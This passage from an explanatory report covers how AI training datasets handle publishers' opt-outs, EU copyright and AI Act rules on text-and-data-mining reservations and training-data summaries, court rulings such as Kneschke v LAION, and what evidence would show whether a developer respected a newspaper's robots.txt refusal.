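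The two approaches are easy to confuse because the Apertus project also describes its sources as permissively licensed. For web text, this means the licence that the compilers of a dataset such as FineWeb-2 put on their collection. The newspaper never licensed the hospital story to the compilers. The Common Pile requires a licence that covers the text itself, so it leaves the story out even if the newspaper has never edited its robots.txt. Apertus applies this stricter rule to computer code, some of which comes from the Common Pile.

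To test the collection, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. This is stronger evidence than the paired runs in one respect, since the developer excluded nearly the whole commercial web rather than 8% of it. But the Llama models were about two years old when Comma matched them in 2025. The comparison also isn't controlled, because data filtering and training methods improved in between, which could hide some of the performance lost by excluding unlicensed text.

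The Common Pile would also skew what a model learns about the world in its own way. American federal documents are in the public domain, so it could include a government report on hospital closures, but it would include almost no commercial newspapers. The training data might therefore contain national statistics on closures but no account of what happened in a particular town.

### What one refusal is worth in a negotiation

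None of these studies looked at negotiations, so what they imply for bargaining is an inference. A developer has little reason to pay a newspaper more for training text than it would lose by going without it. If the facts also appear elsewhere, that loss is close to zero, and the newspaper has little leverage in threatening to withhold its archive. Judging by these tests, even a joint refusal by 1,158 news publishers would have been a weak threat.

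Medical publishers may be in a better position to bargain. Nine sites held about 10 billion tokens of refused text, and restoring that text measurably improved a model. If most of the good sources in a field refuse together, a developer can't get comparable text elsewhere. Nine sites are also easier to organise than a thousand newspapers, although each would be tempted to sell while the others still refused.

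AI companies' spending suggests that benchmarks understate the value of what publishers sell. No result in these studies would justify the reported price of OpenAI's contract with News Corp. Part of the money presumably pays for new articles, the right to quote them and a lower risk of lawsuits. A newspaper probably has more leverage when chatbots need its latest articles to answer current questions than when a company trains its next model.

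The same results weaken the case for ignoring opt-outs. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect robots.txt because their results suggest that capable models can be trained that way. A company that says complying would weaken its models too much would need to show a loss in performance that these tests missed, most likely in large models or specialised fields.

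## European rules on opting out and disclosing training data

Apertus applies opt-outs more strictly than robots.txt requires, but most developers don't. A newspaper that objects to training therefore needs to know whether the law backs its objection and whether it could prove a breach. European Union copyright law gives some opt-outs legal force, and the EU's AI law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

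### What Article 4 permits

A developer that downloads the hospital story makes a copy, which EU copyright law allows only with the owner's permission or under a legal exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides an exception for text and data mining, defined as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and correlations. Both companies and researchers can use the exception if they have lawful access to the work, and they can keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

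The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For content on the open web, the reservation should be in a form such as "machine-readable means". The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models then need the rights holder's authorisation. A European newspaper that has never stated a preference has therefore left its stories open to mining, but if it objects in the right form, it can treat unlicensed copying as infringement.

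Article 3 contains a second exception, for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of it. A university with lawful access to the hospital story can mine it regardless of the newspaper's robots.txt.

### When a refusal counts as machine-readable

Article 4 doesn't specify a format for opting out. Many publishers banned scraping in their terms of service long before they edited robots.txt, so courts have had to decide whether a ban written in ordinary legal prose is enough. Two courts in Hamburg have given the most detailed answers.

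The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image models. LAION had copied Kneschke's work from a stock photo agency's website in 2021 to check with a trained model whether the caption matched the picture. The agency's terms of use contained a reservation of rights. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It suggested in passing that Article 4 would not have protected LAION, because the agency's terms might count as machine-readable now that language models can read prose. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the court also held that Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation, even though the agency was only a licensee.

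The Hamburg Higher Regional Court confirmed the result on December 10, 2025, but disagreed with the lower court about Article 4. According to *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the policy organisation Open Future, the judges held that software must be able to interpret a refusal, not just capture its text, well enough to exclude the content automatically. They based their assessment on the technology of 2021, when software could not reliably do this with prose, so the agency's terms were not a valid opt-out and Article 4 also covered LAION. The case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

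Courts in two other countries have also addressed the question, and they disagree too.

| Court | Date | Does a refusal in ordinary prose count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Hamburg Regional Court | 2024 | Possibly, since language models can read it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | Yes, if the policy is on a public web page |
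| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | No, judged by the technology of 2021 |

None of these cases concerned training itself, since LAION made its copies to test captions and the Dutch and Danish cases had nothing to do with AI training. The last row may also soon be out of date, as Open Future points out, because a court judging copies made in 2025 could find that software had become good enough to read a terms page. Such a ruling would help publishers who never edited robots.txt, but it would also oblige developers to run a language model over the legal pages of millions of sites and act on its interpretation, even when it was wrong. LAION argued on appeal that a refusal should count only if software can find, understand and classify it without risk of misinterpretation.

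Robots.txt is the safer choice for the newspaper, because any well-built crawler can parse and obey a Disallow rule. But the rule only controls fetching, usually by one named crawler. If the newspaper disallows only GPTBot, a court might not accept that it has reserved its rights against a developer that gets the story from Common Crawl. The Higher Regional Court noticed a similar weakness in the photo agency's terms, which did not mention text and data mining and so needed interpretation. The express reservation in Cloudflare's Content Signals policy may fail the same test, because it sits in comment lines and software can easily obey only the short signal that follows.

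### The EU's top court and the Hungarian publisher

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on these issues. Its first case about generative AI is *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on their articles and reproduced them in chatbot answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

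Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges of the Court of Justice of the EU, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. It doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his advice. He wants the court to leave the training questions unanswered because no evidence shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that training is not an "online use" of a publication, so the EU's special right for press publishers doesn't cover it. In case the judges want his view on the text and data mining exception, he says it generally permits training.

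Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves copying, so developers need a copyright exception. The three-step test, an international rule, allows such exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He sees no reason in that test to read Article 4 more narrowly, but warns that some of his views on these side questions are provisional.

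Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026) is right about chatbot answers, but the adviser's opinion on training favours Google. For answers, the adviser, Szpunar, would look at how the chatbot reached the article and what it did with it. Getting around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, would count against the provider, as would an answer that recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot could still report facts, such as the date of a hospital's closure and its number of beds, without infringing the newspaper's right.

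If the judges follow this reasoning, a network block may give the newspaper a stronger claim than robots.txt, which by itself stops nothing. That is an inference from the paywall example, and the court may draw the line elsewhere. The competition law scholar Thibault Schrepel raises a different objection in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found.

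For AI training, Like Company's difficulty with evidence matters more than any of the legal doctrine. The company took its claim to the EU's highest court and still could not show that a model had been trained on its articles.

### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The policy must include finding and respecting reservations of rights under Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive. The copyright duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to Open Future (2026). Both duties apply wherever the model was trained, so they also cover American companies that train outside the EU.

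Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that helps them show compliance. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt, but the promise covers a later version of the standard only if the IETF has demonstrated that both AI companies and site owners can implement it. The Commission's AI Office also supervises companies that haven't signed.

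Signatories also promise to follow other machine-readable formats if a European or international standards body has adopted them or a process run by the Commission has identified them. The Commission's process has been slow. It took comments from December 1, 2025 to January 23, 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The Commission evaluated seven formats and met strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* by CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. It held a workshop on June 2, 2026 and published a summary report. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) calls the report an important step. The Commission then postponed the second workshop, where it had hoped to reach agreement.

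*Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project blog, argues that none of the seven formats is fit for purpose. It singles out the TDM Reservation Protocol and a format from the Creator Assertions Working Group, which attaches the owner's statement to the file itself. It argues that such labels are easy to alter, that websites routinely strip them, and that they can't reliably show who owns a work. The post also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. The blog's sponsors would have to implement whatever the Commission chooses, so its criticism is to be expected, but it is correct that websites strip labels.

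A study for the European Commission found that current opt-out mechanisms are "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study supports an EU registry where rights holders would record their opt-outs against a digital fingerprint, a code that software computes from the content itself. The fingerprint stays the same when someone renames the file or changes its format, and it can match near-identical copies.

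Fingerprints would also cover copies that the newspaper's robots.txt can't, because a word-for-word copy on an aggregator's site would still match the newspaper's entry. A rewritten version probably wouldn't match. Registering a text wouldn't establish who owns it, so if the newspaper built its story around the hospital's press release, both might register nearly the same words. The UK government considered a similar registry in 2024 and has since shelved its plan for an opt-out system.

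In the last week of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on their own initiative that by 2027 they would support a single signal that lets websites refuse AI training by every crawler at once. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal, which uses the IETF group's definition of training and adds a few lines to robots.txt that many crawlers can already read. Cooper points out that the proposal has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft, and that it offers no matching signal for search.

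The signal would still fill the gap that a rule against GPTBot leaves, because it expresses a refusal to every developer. Its legal weight is less certain. A signatory could argue that the Code doesn't yet oblige it to obey a format that is neither a new version of robots.txt nor on the Commission's list. But the Code's process is meant to identify formats already in wide use, and one that four of the largest companies have adopted would be a strong candidate. Developers may therefore end up writing the opt-out that the law requires them to respect. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from October 19, favors a developed standard and a public EU registry. It says that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected.

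Data protection law may give AI developers another reason to obey robots.txt, because news stories contain names and other personal information. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted guidelines on scraping for AI. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft advises developers to avoid sites that refuse scrapers through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a captcha. Comments on the draft closed on October 30, and the final text may differ.

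### What a training summary contains

The Commission published a template for the public summaries in July 2025. A developer has to describe the public and private datasets it used and list all the large public ones. For text it scraped itself, it has to name its crawlers, state the collection period, describe the type of content, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

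The domain rule helps small publishers less than it seems to. A large company that had scraped all 15.9 million domains in C4 would have to name about 1.6 million of them, and a newspaper of any size would have a fair chance of appearing. A small company would have to name only 1,000, because its list is limited to 5% of domains (795,000 here) or 1,000, whichever is lower. The 1,000 limit applies to any crawl of more than 20,000 domains, so a small company's list will show the largest sites and almost no local news.

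The table shows what the newspaper could learn about the hospital story, depending on how the story reached the developer.

| Route into the training set | What the summary has to give | What the newspaper can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | Crawler names, period, top domains | Whether its domain is a large source, and roughly when the crawler was active |
| A large public dataset, such as FineWeb | The dataset's name | Often more, because it can search the dataset for its own address |
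| A private or licensed collection | A description | Probably nothing about its own pages |
| A copy on an aggregator's site | The aggregator's domain, if large enough | Nothing that connects the copy to the newspaper |

The first row gives publishers limited information. A listed domain shows that the crawler collected the newspaper's pages, but not which ones, or whether the developer's filters later deleted them. If the domain isn't listed, the crawler may still have collected its pages, because the newspaper may fall below the cut-off.

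Dates are the other weak point, because they can determine whether a copy was legal. Suppose the newspaper refused a developer's crawler in August 2023, and the developer's summary names the newspaper's domain with a collection period from January 2022 to March 2026. Article 4 probably allowed the crawler to copy stories in 2022, but the developer needed a licence to copy them in 2024. The newspaper can't tell from the summary when the copying took place. Article 4 also doesn't specify whether a developer may keep using its 2022 copies after the newspaper objects.

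The public summary for Apertus 1.5 shows how useful disclosure can be when a developer has little to hide. It gives dates for the training data and for the older robots.txt files the team used to filter it, so a newspaper that opted out between those dates can tell that the filter missed its refusal. Because Apertus took its web text from public datasets, the newspaper can also look up its own pages there. Apertus is the best case, though. A company that runs its own crawler can fill in every field of the summary template without giving the newspaper a way to look up its stories in the data.

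Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles. A training data summary listing the company's domains would have been some evidence, though Google could have answered that filters removed the text before training.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can check whether a company's summary follows the template, and the Commission has said that it will. The check covers form and completeness, so a newspaper may not learn from it whether a particular list is accurate.

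The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a five-year limitation period that any of six investigative steps would restart, up to a cap of ten years. If a breach ended in August 2026 and the AI Office took such a step in 2030, it would have until 2035 to impose a fine. The long period is useful because evidence about a training set often emerges years later through a lawsuit or a leak. Companies under investigation would see the Office's file only through outside advisers, which should make others more willing to supply confidential evidence.

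A fine would not compensate the newspaper. To recover damages, it would have to sue in a national court and show that the developer had copied its stories. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about the use of works from particular domains, but answering is voluntary. It also points to existing remedies under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets courts order disclosure in some infringement cases. A court will usually want some sign of infringement, which the newspaper lacks, before ordering disclosure.

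The rules may change again. The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive and has promised to consider further ways for rights holders to get information. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission also opened a consultation on AI and copyright, which ran until November 3.

### How the American position differs

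American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4, and whether training is legal depends mainly on fair use. A developer that ignored a refusal in robots.txt could still win in an American court, whereas in the EU it would lose the text and data mining exception.

Website owners in the United States therefore try to enforce their refusals through other laws. Reddit's suits rely on its user agreement and on the ban on getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. That ban fits robots.txt poorly, because a crawler can ignore the file without breaking through any barrier. It fits a paywall, captcha or network block much better, so in both Europe and the United States an owner who uses one of these is in a stronger position than one who has only posted a request.

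The AI Act may still help American publishers. Companies that sign the Code commit to having their crawlers follow robots.txt, and few would want to run one crawler for European sites and another for everyone else. Szpunar discusses whether European copyright law itself protects works against training outside the EU, but he advises the court not to answer the training questions, so the judgment may not settle this.

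### Whether the summaries should contain more

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that called EU law insufficient to deal with generative AI and asked for more transparency. As the table above shows, the summaries are weak for rights holders, who can't tell from a list of domains whether anyone copied a given story. Creative Commons wants the template to be filled in better and bots to be reliably identified.

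The Commission told Parliament that the disclosure duty has to take account of trade secrets. This concern has some merit, because the mix of sources in a training set affects how good a model is, and a rival could learn a lot from a full list of addresses with token counts. The other common defence, that nobody could list every page, is weaker. FineWeb-Edu records the web address of every snippet, and Common Crawl publishes an index of billions of pages each year. A log entry of 200 bytes for each of the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release would take up about 430 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of that release's compressed files. Since developers can keep such a list, the dispute is about who may see it.

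One proposal, a rebuttable presumption of use, would have courts assume that a developer had trained on a work unless the developer showed otherwise. In *The Battle for Data*, a brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) treats this presumption and a duty to license every item as major barriers for AI companies. Biga prefers the current opt-out and argues that copyright still protects authors against what a trained model produces.

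That last point helps the newspaper only when a model reproduces its wording. A model can learn the facts of the hospital story, and much of its style, without repeating a sentence. A presumption would deal with the evidence problem directly, because a developer with good records could rebut it quickly and one without them would have a reason to start keeping some. It would be hardest on small developers who inherited poorly documented datasets. Apertus's developers would have little trouble, since their data is public.

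### What better evidence would look like

To find out whether a developer respected its refusal, the newspaper needs to match several records, and different people hold them.

| Record | Who has it now | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Server log of the crawler's visit | The newspaper, or its content delivery network | That the crawler fetched the story, and when |
| Dated copy of robots.txt | The newspaper; Common Crawl and the Internet Archive for many sites | What the newspaper had refused on that day |
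| The developer's crawl log | The developer | Which pages it took, including those it collected under another name |
| List of texts left after filtering | The developer | Whether the story entered the training set, and from which address |
| Record of which datasets went into which model | The developer | Which of the company's models learned from it |

The newspaper can cover the first two rows today, at almost no cost, by saving its logs and keeping a dated copy of robots.txt each time the file changes. Copies held by a third party are stronger evidence in a dispute because nobody can accuse the newspaper of altering them. Common Crawl's copies are useful but incomplete.

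Developers control the rest, and the public template doesn't require page-level records. Requiring developers to keep crawl logs, including the version of robots.txt read before each visit, would help the newspaper more than a longer list of domains. It would also protect careful developers, who could use the logs to show that a disputed copy predated the refusal. The rule would need to cover text from vendors and public datasets too, or companies could avoid keeping records by buying data instead of crawling.

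None of this requires the developer to publish its list. An auditor could compare the newspaper's web addresses and fingerprints with the developer's records and report only the matches and their dates. The fingerprints would also find copies on aggregators' sites, which a search by address misses. Britain's competition regulator will have similar access to Google's systems, though only to enforce competition rules. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious body to do the audit or appoint an auditor. The auditor would still depend on the developer providing complete records, and a developer that had scraped under a false name would have little reason to include that log. The newspaper could find such a gap if its own server log showed visits from the developer's network that were missing from the developer's records.
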